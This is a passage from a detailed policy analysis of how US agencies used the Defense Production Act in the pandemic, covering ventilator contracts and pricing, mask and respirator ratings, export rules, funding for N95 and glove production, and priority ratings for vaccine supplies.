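| GM with Ventec | Yes | 30,000 | $16,300 | End of August | 30,000 |
| Hamilton Medical | No | 25,574 | $21,600 | July 3 | At most 4,518 |
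| Vyaire Medical | Yes | 22,000 | $18,500 | June 29 | At most 4,000 |

HHS cut the Philips, Hamilton and Vyaire contracts short at the end of August, so their totals do not show how many ventilators those companies could eventually have made. Philips said it was on schedule when HHS ended its contract. Hamilton and Vyaire were behind their original schedules, although HHS may have agreed to later dates.

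Vyaire and Hamilton had similar orders and deadlines, but only Vyaire had a rating. Both hired workers and expanded production. By the time their reduced contracts ended in September, each would have delivered less than a fifth of its original order. Two companies are too few to show that ratings made no difference, and GM also helped Hamilton find suppliers. Still, Vyaire's result shows that a rating did not guarantee timely delivery.

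The two contracts that were fulfilled in full relied on carmakers with spare factory space and large supplier networks. GM assembled its ventilators by hand at hundreds of new workstations in a plant that had been idle. The two contracts' share of the rated ventilators rose from 44 percent in the original plans to about 60 percent after the cuts to Philips and Vyaire.

Those cuts also help resolve a contradiction in the GAO audit. According to its summary, nearly all of the roughly 181,000 rated ventilators had arrived by September 2020, but an official cited in the main text said only that a majority had. Philips and Vyaire alone left at least 48,700 undelivered, so the government can have received at most about 132,000, or 73 percent of the original total. "Nearly all" could be right only as a share of the reduced orders.

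The count of nine rated contracts is uncertain because GAO left out four announced actions, including some for ventilators, for which HHS had not supplied documents. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS announced five rated ventilator contracts on April 13, worth $533.2 million in total. GAO gives values for four of them, which leaves about $64 million for the fifth, with General Electric. That is far less than the $336 million for General Electric's work with Ford, so the company probably had a second rated contract that is missing from GAO's list.

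Poor records also made it harder to manage late deliveries. The HHS OIG audit found that HHS did not always monitor contractors properly, and it recommended better procedures for deciding whether delays were excusable under the contract. It concluded that HHS could not determine whether its spending on the ventilators was reasonable.

### What the government paid Philips

HHS already had a contract for cheap ventilators when the pandemic began. In 2014 it hired Philips to develop a model for the stockpile, with an option to buy 10,000 at $3,280 each. After repeated delays, HHS exercised the option in September 2019. *The Trump Administration's Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020), from the Democratic-led House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy, draws on thousands of pages of documents to describe what happened next.

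Philips offered on January 21, 2020, to speed up deliveries, and HHS did not reply for six weeks. HHS then agreed to a contract change that Philips said would help it move faster, before asking how much time the change would save. Philips answered that it could not promise any improvement. HHS still signed the change on March 11, removing the interim deadlines and giving Philips until September 2022 to deliver all 10,000 ventilators. Under the old schedule, the first 2,500 had been due in June 2020.

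Meanwhile, Navarro led the White House's negotiation of a new contract. The government accepted Philips's first offer of 43,000 Trilogy EV300 ventilators at $15,000 each. The House subcommittee found no sign that officials had tried to get a lower price or used the act to obtain more of the cheaper model. It judged the two models functionally identical and put the possible overpayment at $504 million, the difference in price multiplied by 43,000.

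Philips disputed this, saying that the 2014 agreement was mainly for research and set a price below commercial rates, MedTech Dive reported. A spokesman also told ProPublica that the EV300's list price was $21,000 and that the $15,000 reflected the cost of fast delivery (*The Trump Administration Is Backing Out of a $647 Million Ventilator Deal*). The first point is somewhat persuasive, since the government had paid about $14 million toward developing the cheaper model, and a price agreed years before a pandemic is a poor guide to prices during one.

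The prices other buyers paid for the EV300 are stronger evidence. Between December 2019 and May 2020, 92 other American purchasers ordered 5,339 of them, and none paid more than the government. A buyer in Missouri paid $9,327 for a single machine, and one in Florida paid $10,400 each for 155. At the Florida price, 43,000 ventilators would have cost about $198 million less. That difference is well below the subcommittee's headline figure but still large, and only a real gain in delivery speed could have justified it.

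The price limit on rated orders offered little protection, because Philips could argue that no other customer had placed a comparable order. But HHS contracting staff could still bargain over other terms under the rating. Navarro had promised Philips half the money in advance, about $323 million, and the staff cut this to 10 percent.

HHS canceled the last 30,700 machines, so it never paid the full price. By the subcommittee's method, the overpayment on the 12,300 that Philips delivered would be about $144 million, plus whatever the government paid to end the contract. The House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2020) asked HHS in September for the amount of that payment, warning that a generous settlement could reduce the savings of more than $400 million from the cancellation.

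### Deliveries after the spring peak

In late March, New York's governor was asking for 30,000 more ventilators, and the national stockpile had only about 16,660 ready to send. The new contracts could do little for hospitals that were short in April. According to the American Hospital Association notice *HHS to increase Strategic National Stockpile's ventilator count* (2020), contractors had agreed to supply 6,190 machines by May 8 and another 29,510 by June 1, together about a quarter of the 137,431 planned for the year. When HHS announced the GM contract, most of the deliveries were already scheduled for well after the expected peak.

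A few early machines may have mattered a great deal. Weiss Memorial Hospital in Chicago received some of GM's first ventilators, and one patient there recalled hearing from staff that the hospital had been running out. GM and Ventec publicized this story, so it is not neutral evidence, but it shows how a small shipment could help if it reached the right hospital in time.

By early summer, when deliveries to the stockpile grew, most doctors were reserving ventilators for the most critically ill patients because so many patients put on them had died. HHS said at the start of September that the stockpile had never run short. The national shortage officials feared in March did not occur on the scale they expected, so most of the ventilators ordered under rated contracts became a reserve for a later wave.

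Buying that insurance was reasonable in March, when American hospitals had about 65,000 ventilators suitable for critically ill coronavirus patients and one doctor estimated that 960,000 people would need one. But HHS was slow to adjust. The Associated Press reported in May that the government had ordered nearly 200,000 machines, about twice what experts then thought the country would need (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full*, 2020). HHS did not announce the cancellations until more than three months later.

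HHS then canceled the remaining deliveries from Philips, Hamilton and Vyaire, removing almost 70,000 ventilators from its orders. It said it ended the Hamilton and Vyaire deliveries because the stockpile had reached its maximum capacity, with nearly 120,000 ventilators available. It would not discuss its reasons for canceling the Philips order, which was under internal investigation and legal review.

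Most of the surplus stayed in the stockpile for later waves and other emergencies. The White House also pushed the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to buy thousands of ventilators and donate them abroad, some to wealthy countries. USAID's inspector general found that the agency's own COVID-19 strategy did not support the decision, according to American Oversight's *USAID Watchdog Report Sheds Light on U.S. Ventilator Exports During Pandemic* (2021).

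GM handed the Kokomo operation to Ventec, which planned to keep making its five-in-one machine there. Philips still owed the stockpile almost all of the 10,000 low-cost ventilators that HHS had ordered before the pandemic.

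## Masks: priority, export limits and paid expansion

Agencies used more of the act's powers for masks than for ventilators. They placed rated orders, limited exports, brought hoarding charges, paid for new production lines and set up a voluntary agreement. The table lists days from the national emergency declaration of March 13, 2020.

| Action | Date in 2020 | Days after the declaration |
|---|---|---|
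| HHS lists scarce goods that nobody may hoard | March 25 | 12 |
| HHS places its first rated order for respirators | March 26 | 13 |
| FEMA's export limits take effect | April 7 | 25 |
| FEMA places its first rated order for respirators | April 15 | 33 |
| Defense Department funds the first N95 expansion projects | April 15 | 33 |
| FEMA establishes the voluntary agreement | August 17 | 157 |
| FEMA publishes the agreement's plan for protective equipment | December 8 | 270 |

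Most of these measures started within five weeks, but they differed greatly in how many masks they could add.

### Rated orders for 889 million respirators

HHS and FEMA placed 12 rated contracts and task orders for respirators with five companies between March and August 2020, according to GAO. The contracts and orders covered about 889 million N95s and similar models and were initially worth $623.5 million, or about 70 cents each.

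American factories made about 46 million N95s in March 2020. At that rate they would have needed 19 months to fill these orders, even if they had supplied nobody else. A priority rating could move the government's orders ahead of others, but most of the respirators would have to come from imports or from production lines not yet built.

FEMA reported that it had received 166.5 million respirators by September 10. HHS, which had ordered many more, gave GAO no delivery figures. Confirmed deliveries were 19 percent of the respirators the two agencies ordered, though the true share was probably higher. A later GAO summary lists "over 800 million" respirators as an example of the act's output, but that is the number agencies ordered under priority ratings, not the number delivered.

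All six of FEMA's orders went to 3M, which was then making about 35 million N95s a month in the United States, roughly three-quarters of national output. FEMA's figure of 166.5 million exactly matches the number of respirators that 3M agreed in April to import, mainly from China, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the figure records those imports, the only rated respirators with confirmed deliveries came mostly from a foreign factory, not from delaying other American customers' orders.

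### The dispute with 3M

HHS signed a $172.9 million rated contract with 3M on March 26, so the company already had a priority order when President Trump issued the *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company* on April 2. Trump's order directed FEMA to use all its authority under the act to acquire N95s from 3M's subsidiaries or affiliates. It did not mention exports and, like the General Motors order, left the quantity to an official and set no price or delivery date.

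The quarrel was over requests the administration had made separately the weekend before. In a statement on April 3, 3M (2020) said the administration had asked it to bring in more respirators from its overseas factories, which it was glad to do, and to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The company objected to the export request, arguing that health workers in those countries depended on 3M and that other governments would retaliate by holding back their own respirators, leaving the United States with fewer than before. PBS's *3M fires back at Trump over order to produce more face masks* called such a spat between a president and a leading manufacturer unusual but not unprecedented.

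3M and the administration settled on April 6, four days after the order. Under the plan 3M (2020) announced, it would import 166.5 million respirators over three months and keep exporting to Canada and Latin America. The administration promised to work to remove export and regulatory restrictions that stood in the way. Trump said "the 3M saga ends very happily", according to Caixin Global's *Amid Medical Supply Spat With Canada, US Gives 3M Green Light* (2020).

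The government gained more from the imports than it could have from an export ban. The plan was to import 55.5 million respirators a month. A ban could have kept at most 35 million a month in the country, which was 3M's entire American output, and most of those were probably staying already.

3M had a commercial interest in keeping its foreign customers, but its warning about retaliation was also reasonable. The company needed China's permission to export respirators from its factory there, and had just received permission for 10 million. An American export ban that week would have given China an obvious reason to refuse further shipments.

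How much the president's order contributed is less clear. The government had asked for more imports before Trump signed it, and 3M had begun arranging them. But the final plan called for almost 17 times as many masks as the shipment China had approved, and public pressure may well have raised the number. The order could not force China to release masks, so the administration's promise to help with export restrictions may have mattered as much as its legal authority over 3M.

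Unless 3M's output rose very quickly, the plan also diverted many respirators from buyers in other countries. The company said it was making N95s at a worldwide rate of 1.1 billion a year, so the promised imports equaled about 60 percent of its global production over three months. FEMA placed its last order with 3M on August 29, which suggests that the deliveries took longer than the planned three months.

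Some supplies arrived sooner because of faster transport. On March 29, FEMA launched Project Air Bridge to fly in medical goods from overseas manufacturers, which FEMA said cut shipping times from weeks to days. The project required planes and money, but no order to a manufacturer.

### FEMA's export rule

On April 3, the day 3M published its objection, Trump signed a memorandum telling FEMA to keep scarce protective equipment in the country. The memorandum's stated targets were brokers, distributors and other intermediaries who diverted goods overseas. FEMA carried out the memorandum through the pandemic's only allocation order, *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020), which it published on April 10.

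The rule covered N95s, other disposable filtering respirators, reusable rubber-type respirators and their filters, surgical masks, and medical gloves. Customs officers had to hold any commercial shipment of these goods before it left the country. FEMA then decided whether to allow the export, return the shipment for domestic use, or buy some or all of it with a rated order. FEMA had to decide within a "reasonable time", but the rule set no fixed deadline. FEMA could consider domestic need, the effect on supply chains, signs of hoarding, the quality of the goods, humanitarian concerns and foreign relations.

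FEMA received its authority from the Secretary of Homeland Security on April 1. Its export limits took effect on April 7, just six days later and three days before the rule was published. A rule with one narrow purpose was evidently quicker to write than FEMA's general priority rules, which followed in May.

The rule exempted established exporters from the start. A US manufacturer could keep shipping to foreign customers if it had supplied them continuously since at least January 1, 2020, and had sold at least 80 percent of its domestic output of the item in the United States over the previous 12 months. FEMA said this would protect existing trade relationships and meet humanitarian needs. 3M had given similar reasons a week earlier, and the exemption would have covered its exports if it met the 80 percent test.

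FEMA added ten more exemptions from April 17, which it listed in the Federal Register's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020):

- shipments to US territories
- donations by nonprofit groups to foreign charities or governments
- transfers from a US company's domestic facilities to its own or affiliated facilities abroad
- goods sent abroad for assembly into medical kits for sale in the United States
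- sealed medical kits that could not be taken apart without damage
- diplomatic shipments by foreign embassies
- shipments to US military bases and embassies
- foreign goods merely passing through the United States
- goods for use in Canada or Mexico
- shipments by or for the US government

For half of these exemptions, including the one for Canada and Mexico, the exporter had to file a letter confirming the shipment's purpose. FEMA could also withdraw an exemption and review a shipment in full.

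So within ten days of taking effect, the rule no longer restricted most of the trade that 3M had defended. It mainly restricted traders who had bought masks in the United States to sell abroad. That was a sensible target, since such sales took masks from American buyers without supplying any long-standing foreign customer. But the narrower rule probably kept far fewer masks in the country than a general export ban would have, at least before any retaliation.

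FEMA planned to keep the export limits for four months but kept them for almost fifteen. It revised the list of restricted goods in August 2020 and again in December, when the Federal Register's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce and Critical Health and Medical Resources* (2020) added certain syringes and needles for the coming vaccinations. The rule expired on June 30, 2021, according to FEMA's *Information Update about the Export Allocation Rule on Medical Supplies and Equipment* (2021).

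### Hoarding cases

Section 102 of the act forbids people from accumulating designated goods beyond their reasonable needs or reselling them above prevailing market prices. HHS designated 15 categories on March 25, including respirators, masks and gloves, and the Justice Department set up a task force to investigate violations. The Congressional Research Service reported that prosecutors charged a New York resident on April 24 and two more people on April 28.

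GAO describes one case in which the government seized more than 100,000 face masks, 10,000 surgical gowns, nearly 2,500 full-body suits and more than 500,000 pairs of gloves from a single defendant. In early September, states and other governments were still waiting for 15.8 million surgical masks from FEMA, about 150 times the number of masks seized in that case.

The cases may have deterred others from hoarding, and seizure figures would not show that effect. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the act does not define when a price exceeds the prevailing market price, or set standards for using these powers. Prices also rise quickly in a shortage for reasons other than hoarding, so a vague limit could discourage honest traders from buying masks abroad at a high price and selling them where they were needed.

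### The voluntary agreement

The voluntary agreement was also supposed to help with distribution by letting suppliers and the government decide together where scarce goods should go. President Trump delegated the power to make such agreements on March 27. FEMA needed the attorney general's approval and did not establish the agreement until August 17, 143 days later.

The agreement created a committee of federal agencies, manufacturers, distributors and other industry representatives. A senior FEMA official chaired it and made the decisions. The committee still needed a specific plan for each kind of product. FEMA published the plan for protective equipment on December 8. It let agencies coordinate the distribution of supplies and collect data from companies to estimate demand.

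By then infections had been surging since October. The protective equipment group met through spring 2021. The groups for medical devices, test kits and drugs met between June and August 2021 and found no need to continue. A fifth group worked on medical gases, chiefly oxygen.

The agreement thus came too late to guide distribution in the spring of 2020. FEMA officials told GAO that the agreement had given them a list of industry contacts and channels of communication that did not exist when the pandemic began, and that they could set up a similar one faster next time. This is plausible, because much of the delay came from setting one up for the first time. Still, the agreement was written to last only through 2025, so its value for later emergencies depends on whether agencies keep renewing such agreements when there is no crisis.

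### Who paid for the increase in N95 production

American N95 production rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021. By then domestic manufacturers could more than meet estimated US demand.

Four federally funded projects added over 50 million masks a month, according to GAO. That is a little more than a fifth of the increase. For the other 185 million or so, GAO points to manufacturers' additional investments but doesn't break them down by company.

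GAO's list of awards shows what the government was buying. The dollar amounts cover only the government's share, and the capacity figures are what the companies agreed to add.

| Company | Award date in 2020 | Government share | Planned addition per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | April 15 | $27.3 million | 12 million |
| O&M Halyard | April 15 | $29.3 million | 12.5 million |
| 3M | April 17 | $76.0 million | 13 million |
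| 3M | May 1 | $126.0 million | 26 million |
| Moldex-Metric | May 8 | $20.1 million | 5 million |
| Total | | $278.7 million | 68.5 million |

Even if all five projects had reached full output by May 2021, they would have accounted for only 29 percent of the national increase. But they were cheap. The government paid about 34 cents for each respirator of added annual capacity, roughly half the price of one respirator, and the new lines could keep producing year after year if somebody bought the output.

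Some of the private expansion began without federal money. 3M said it had started raising production in January, before any use of the act, and had doubled its worldwide output by early April. It also expected to increase its American output from 35 million to 50 million a month by June, through investments it had begun before its first federal award. Part of that increase may later have overlapped with government-funded projects.

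Some or all of the remaining 185 million may also have depended on the government. Agencies had ordered 889 million respirators, and a large federal order gives a manufacturer good reason to add a production line at its own expense. But hospitals and states were also trying to buy as many respirators as they could. The figures show who received federal money for expansion, but they cannot separate the effect of federal orders from that of general demand.

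N95 manufacturers also had a good starting point because they met most of the country's demand before the pandemic, largely from construction and mining. They could redirect respirators to health workers at once and add equipment to factories that already made them.

Filter fabric was another constraint, since many holders of rated orders were competing for it. Between May and July 2020 the government also committed $18.2 million to three projects to expand the fabric supply. Together they could provide enough material for almost 2 billion N95s a year if the companies made no fabric for surgical masks. The new machines came too late for the spring shortage.

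### How much of the funding came under the act

GAO counted 60 medical expansion projects, worth about $3.1 billion through September 2021, but that total can overstate the act's role. Only six, worth about $200 million (about 6 percent of the money), were formally Title III projects. Agencies funded the other 54, which had similar aims, under other laws.

Title III also formally funded only a small share of the N95 expansion. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Defense Department announced $133 million in Title III funding for N95s on April 21. This matches the three April awards in the table, which total $132.6 million and were to add 37.5 million respirators a month. If those were the only N95 projects under Title III, they accounted for at most 16 percent of the national increase. A $75 million Title III investment in nasal swabs brings the total to about $208 million,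 which left little for anything else.

More money had been available. In March 2020 Congress gave the Defense Department $1 billion for purchases under the act, and in April the department set aside $750 million of it for health resources. By November it planned to spend only $213 million on medical supplies. Another $687 million was for defense suppliers in financial trouble, such as aviation and shipbuilding firms, and $100 million was for a loan program. Some congressional offices complained that defense officials treated the money as theirs alone, although the fund is meant to serve the whole government.

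HHS had its own emergency appropriations and could spend them without going through Title III. It did need the Defense Department's contracting staff, and the two departments had trouble transferring money between them until they worked out a procedure. HHS officials later told GAO that requesting a presidential determination under Title III, which no civilian agency had done before, was slow and difficult. HHS therefore had little reason to use Title III when other money was available.

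Congress changed this in March 2021 by appropriating $10 billion specifically for using the act for medical supplies. HHS planned to spend nearly $1.4 billion of that money on protective equipment through fiscal year 2022.

### What funded companies said, and what remained short

GAO interviewed six companies that had received money for expansion. Five said the funding let them expand faster than they could have on their own, and three said they would not have made the investments without it. All six described minor problems with federal contracting tasks, such as writing proposals, negotiating terms and submitting invoices.

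These answers suggest that the money often sped up investment and sometimes made it possible. But as with GAO's interviews about ratings, the sample is too small to represent the industry, and firms that received public money have an incentive to call it useful. The sample also included no manufacturers that expanded without federal money, the natural comparison group. Even if taken at face value, the interviews imply that up to half of these companies might have invested anyway, perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

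Even with this help, supplies were short six months into the pandemic. On September 4, 2020, state, local, tribal and territorial governments had open requests with FEMA for more than 2.7 million medical-grade N95s, 15.8 million surgical masks, 149.3 million nitrile gloves and 8.8 million gowns.

The 2.7 million N95s requested amounted to less than two days of American production at the March 2020 rate. The remaining shortage may have had more to do with particular medical-grade models, or with distribution, than with total output. But the figure covers only requests that governments had sent to FEMA. It leaves out hospitals that bought their own masks or were making staff reuse them, so it understates the shortage.

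FEMA had expected the supply of medical N95s to catch up with demand in January 2021, but in December, with infections rising again, it no longer gave a date. By then, open requests for surgical masks had fallen slightly, to just over 13 million, while those for nitrile gloves had risen to more than 168 million. FEMA had limited glove exports throughout this period, but the United States imported nearly all its nitrile gloves, so there was little domestic production to keep in the country.

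### Nitrile gloves

Paying to expand production was much harder for nitrile gloves, because the United States had almost no glove industry to expand and lacked a domestic supply of the raw material, nitrile butadiene rubber (NBR). By September 2020, agencies had funded one glove project, a $22.4 million award to Renco.

The larger effort came between May and September 2021, when agencies agreed to ten projects for gloves and raw materials. They expected these to add about 1.5 billion gloves a month by September 2024. The first project started more than a year after the N95 awards, and completion was planned for more than four years after the pandemic began, so the projects were preparation for the next emergency.

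Several of the best-known projects stalled before that date:

- **Blue Star NBR** received $123.1 million for a rubber plant in Virginia. Becker's Hospital Review's *$123M nitrile glove plant in stasis after temporary shortage* reported that the plant stood idle and its motors were in storage, while the company needed another $170 million for the glove factory next door.
- **United Safety Technology** won $96.1 million for a glove factory in Baltimore County, Maryland, according to The Baltimore Banner. It had no experience in the business, and Becker's described the Maryland factory as a white elephant.
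- **A New Hampshire glove maker** bought four high-speed production lines but had not finished assembling them when it laid off more than 100 workers, as WAER (2023), a public radio station, reported.

Together, these glove-manufacturing projects had received about $290 million in public money. Vance (2024), then a senator, asked HHS in *Vance Letter to HHS on PPE Shortages* how many of the 2021 contracts were complete and how many gloves they were producing. The letter also listed a $144.8 million contract with SafeSource Direct, a Louisiana company.

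SafeSource got further than the others but did not last. According to the federal Made in America Office, the Department of Homeland Security had three domestic glove suppliers in 2025, all using rubber from Brazil, Italy or South Korea. HHS had just hired SafeSource to build a rubber plant, due in late 2026. But by March 2026 SafeSource had closed in Louisiana, cutting more than 500 jobs, the Coalition for a Prosperous America (2026) reported. The rubber plant is therefore doubtful too.

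In a submission, the Coalition for a Prosperous America (2025), which campaigns for domestic producers, blamed underpriced imports for leaving most of the funded factories unfinished or underused. It later estimated that the country still imports about 99 percent of its nitrile gloves. The coalition has an obvious interest in tariffs, but its explanation fits what happened. Once the shortage ended, buyers could again get cheap gloves from abroad, and a new American factory had to match those prices while still paying for its equipment.

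Timing explains part of the contrast with N95s. Respirator makers received federal money in April and May 2020, when they could sell everything they made, and added lines to working factories. Most glove companies received theirs a year later and had to build an industry, starting with the raw material. Construction money could not give them customers after the emergency. A long-term purchase commitment, which Title III allows, would have addressed that problem more directly, though at a continuing cost to the government.

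The glove failures are also weak evidence about the Defense Production Act itself. The earlier N95 and swab awards had used up roughly all the money that GAO counts as Title III spending, so agencies almost certainly funded the 2021 glove projects under other laws. The act should not be blamed for these factories if it is not credited with most of the $3.1 billion in medical expansion.

A newer project, a large factory in Greenville, South Carolina, that HHS helped to fund, may do better. The coalition describes it as a commercially viable operation that makes gloves from the raw material onward. The ten projects of 2021 were supposed to be making about 18 billion gloves a year by August 2026. That month, HHS was looking for more manufacturers to close an estimated gap of 15 billion gloves in the country's emergency capacity, according to *BARDA Nitrile Glove Manufacturing Capacity RPP 26‑09‑Gloves*,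 a summary of the call for proposals by the consulting firm Everglade.

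## Vaccine inputs: priority when every maker needs the same parts

COVID-19 vaccine makers competed for a long list of inputs, whereas makers of ventilators and respirators competed for one scarce filter fabric. By the end of 2020, all six vaccine companies the US government was backing held priority ratings.

HHS and the Defense Department backed six vaccine makers through Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020: Pfizer (with the German company BioNTech), Moderna, AstraZeneca, Novavax, Sanofi (with GSK) and Janssen, which is part of Johnson & Johnson. According to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), the government's awards from March to November 2020 covered an initial 600 million doses, at an estimated $12.8 billion. Officials spread the money over six companies in case some failed. They also paid five of the companies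 for reaching milestones before regulators had authorized any vaccine, so that doses would be ready as soon as one was shown to work. This probably saved months, but it meant that several manufacturers were buying supplies at the same time for vaccines that might never be used.

### Shared inputs and long waits

One plant usually makes a vaccine's active ingredient, called the drug substance, and another puts the finished vaccine into sterile vials, a step called fill and finish. The first step uses disposable reactor bags, filters, tubing and, for vaccines grown in living cells, culture media. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use messenger RNA (mRNA), also need lipids, the fats that enclose the RNA so it can enter cells. Every vaccine needs vials, syringes and needles.

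*How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021) maps the suppliers behind the leading vaccines. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) uses that information to study the act's effects. The more specialized an input is, the harder it is for a new supplier to enter the market. Some companies further limited their own choice of suppliers. AstraZeneca's strategy was to use the same equipment and supplies in all 20 plants making its vaccine, which helped keep the product consistent but concentrated demand on one supplier, Pall.

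According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed*, one vaccine plant reported waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, were typically ready to ship within a week. In May 2021 an executive at ABEC, which makes reactor bags, said the company's own lead time was 16 to 18 weeks but that many customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months for bags.

Officials worked with the six vaccine manufacturers to list the critical supplies they had in common, then gave priority ratings to contracts for many of those supplies. Of the 73 pandemic ratings GAO counted, 20 were for vaccine supplies and 17 were for vaccines and therapeutics, including the six manufacturers' own contracts.

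The six manufacturers generally credited the ratings with keeping their supplies steady, and most told GAO in March 2021 that shortages were not delaying production. The long waits elsewhere are consistent with this, because ratings could keep American vaccine plants supplied while other buyers went short.

### Who came first among rated buyers

Once every vaccine maker had a rating, the ratings could not determine which of them should get a scarce part. In a hypothetical example, a supplier can make 100 reactor bags a month, and three vaccine makers with DO ratings each order 50 for delivery by the end of the month. The first two orders take all 100 bags. The supplier must reject the third maker's delivery date and offer a later one, even if the third vaccine is the most promising or its factory is the only one ready to start.

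The regulations gave officials two ways to change that result. They could have raised one vaccine to a DX rating, but that needs cabinet-level approval and would have meant favoring it over the others, possibly before the clinical trials were over. They could also have sent the supplier a directive, but a firm cannot pass a directive on to its own suppliers without express permission. All six vaccine contracts had DO ratings, so officials had to handle conflicts between them case by case.

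Operation Warp Speed tried to anticipate these conflicts. DVIDS's *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed’s mission*, a Defense Department news article from December 2020, describes the process. Gregory Gillette, the program's senior counsel, said that officials approved a rating only after working out its benefits and its effects on other companies and products. Navy Captain Brian Durant, who led the manufacturing work, then trained the company receiving the rating to pass it on to its suppliers, and often explained the rules to those suppliers himself. He said the work could extend down to a firm that made a custom screw for one machine.

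Military officers also helped ration supplies after the ratings were in place. The chief executive of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, said in January 2021 that the company was in nearly daily contact with "colonels and majors", the drug companies and their contract manufacturers. Because supply was limited, they had to make trade-offs based on which needs were most urgent.

Officials needed to know what was happening inside the factories to make these trade-offs well. All the companies except Pfizer had agreed to let government staff into their plants, so officials could see production and its problems. The Defense Department also lent 16 quality-control staff to two plants that had not yet hired enough people. These staff did not settle disputes, but a plant without quality control could not have made good use of scarce supplies.

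In principle, officials could send each bag or filter to the plant that would get the most from it. Bown doubts how well this worked, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would decide whether a vaccine could be used, was independent of the officials rationing the supplies. The FDA had not authorized the AstraZeneca, Novavax or Sanofi vaccines by the end of 2021. Officials were deliberately insuring against failure, so it would be unfair to call all the supplies sent to those three a mistake. But when bags and filters were scarce, sending them to those three left fewer for other vaccines.

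The program also helped manufacturers in ways that did not depend on ratings. It sent military-contracted planes to Europe to collect equipment that would have taken weeks by sea, worked with customs officers to speed up imports, and helped foreign technicians get visas. The manufacturers' praise for steady supplies may therefore be partly due to this help.

### Why Pfizer got its rating late

The table uses dates from Bown to show when five of the companies signed a production contract and when they received a rating. Sanofi, which signed on July 30, also had a rating by the end of the year.

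| Company | Production contract in 2020 | DO rating in 2020 | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novavax | July 6 | September 10 | 66 |
| Pfizer | July 21 | December 22 | 154 |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 5 | September 21 | 47 |
| Moderna | August 11 | September 8 | 28 |
| AstraZeneca | October 28 | October 28 | 0 |

Pfizer's delay began in July, when it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion but refused to sign a rated contract. It took no federal money for development, and the government would pay only for doses delivered after the FDA had authorized the vaccine. Pfizer also planned to make the vaccine in its own American plants, where it had made room by moving some of its existing medicines to contractors, so it did not need a rating to get factory space.

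Pfizer needed help getting supplies, and in December its chief executive, Albert Bourla, publicly asked the government to use the act. According to Fierce Pharma, the company could deliver more than the promised 100 million doses in the first half of 2021 only if officials made its suppliers fill its orders quickly. Unnamed sources told the New York Times that officials had concentrated on companies that took federal research money.

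Moncef Slaoui, Operation Warp Speed's chief scientific adviser, gave a similar account to Fortune (2020). He said the companies used the same materials and that the government had obtained priority access for those that agreed to work with it on research. The other companies' ratings may therefore have contributed to Pfizer's shortage. Officials also knew less about Pfizer's suppliers than about any other company's, because they had no observers in its plants.

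By December, the government wanted more doses and Pfizer wanted help getting supplies. The Associated Press reported that they were close to a deal to trade one for the other, according to Talking Points Memo's *DPA Order May Be Used To Help Pfizer Supply US*. Pfizer's new contract, signed on December 22, provided another 100 million doses and came with a priority rating for raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies. The government got the doses by offering priority, without having to compel Pfizer.

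On February 5, 2021, the Biden administration extended Pfizer's priority to cover filling pumps and filtration units. These were probably production equipment, which needed separate authority.

The rating's effect on Pfizer's output is hard to determine. By the end of February, Pfizer had supplied the government with 48 million doses after about ten weeks with a rating, and Moderna had supplied 55 million after almost six months with one. Pfizer's late rating evidently did not leave it far behind. But Pfizer had its own factories and long experience, while Moderna had never made a commercial product, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rating. Weekly releases of all vaccines then tripled, from an average of 8 million doses through mid-February to 24 million in the following weeks, but during that period Pfizer and Moderna were also improving their production yields and Johnson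 & Johnson's vaccine became available.

### Merck and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

Factory space was the more serious problem for Johnson & Johnson. On March 2, 2021, the government agreed to pay Merck, a rival company, $269 million to adapt two plants, one to make the drug substance for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and the other to fill vials. Merck had dropped its own vaccine after disappointing early trials. The government used the act to support the arrangement, but the level of the priority rating is not public.

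The need became more urgent that month, when poor manufacturing practices forced a plant run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions to close for four months. About 195 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and 105 million of the AstraZeneca vaccine, both made at the plant, reportedly went to waste because of contamination or expiry. Emergent was one of the companies with a priority rating, which had helped it get scarce supplies that the plant could not use properly. It still had Defense Department quality-control staff on site in March.

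Merck's help came too late to fill the gap. Its Pennsylvania plant took seven months to start filling vials, and its North Carolina plant produced no drug substance in 2021. In the meantime, the American facilities filling vials with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine got all their drug substance from a plant in the Netherlands. A rating could help Merck get equipment and materials, but workers still had to refit the plants.

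As with General Motors and ventilators, the government probably could not have ordered Merck to do this, because Merck had never supplied its competitor's vaccine. The arrangement depended on Merck's cooperation and on federal money.

### Medicines without a rating

Giving vaccines priority hurt some patients who needed other medicines. Catalent, a contractor that filled vials for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, had already agreed to fill vials of Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease. A rated vaccine order forced Catalent to break that agreement. In December 2020, Tepezza's maker, Horizon, announced a short-term supply disruption and blamed government-mandated vaccine production. Bown notes that nobody knows how many other contracts suppliers broke because of the act.

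Janssen, which had a rating itself, was the manufacturer that warned GAO about supplies for other medicines. Its representatives also thought that giving ratings to several vaccine makers could encourage needless stockpiling, as firms bought materials early for fear of losing them to rated orders later. This stockpiling makes a shortage worse because some buyers hold parts they do not yet need while others wait.

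Federal officials confirmed part of this warning in spring 2021, when they told GAO that priority ratings for vaccine materials were beginning to crowd out producers of other lifesaving medicines, including seasonal flu vaccine. GAO's December 2021 summary attributes the flu example to a manufacturer, but the earlier report attributes it to the officials. Their account is stronger evidence because they were describing a side effect of their own program that had already begun.

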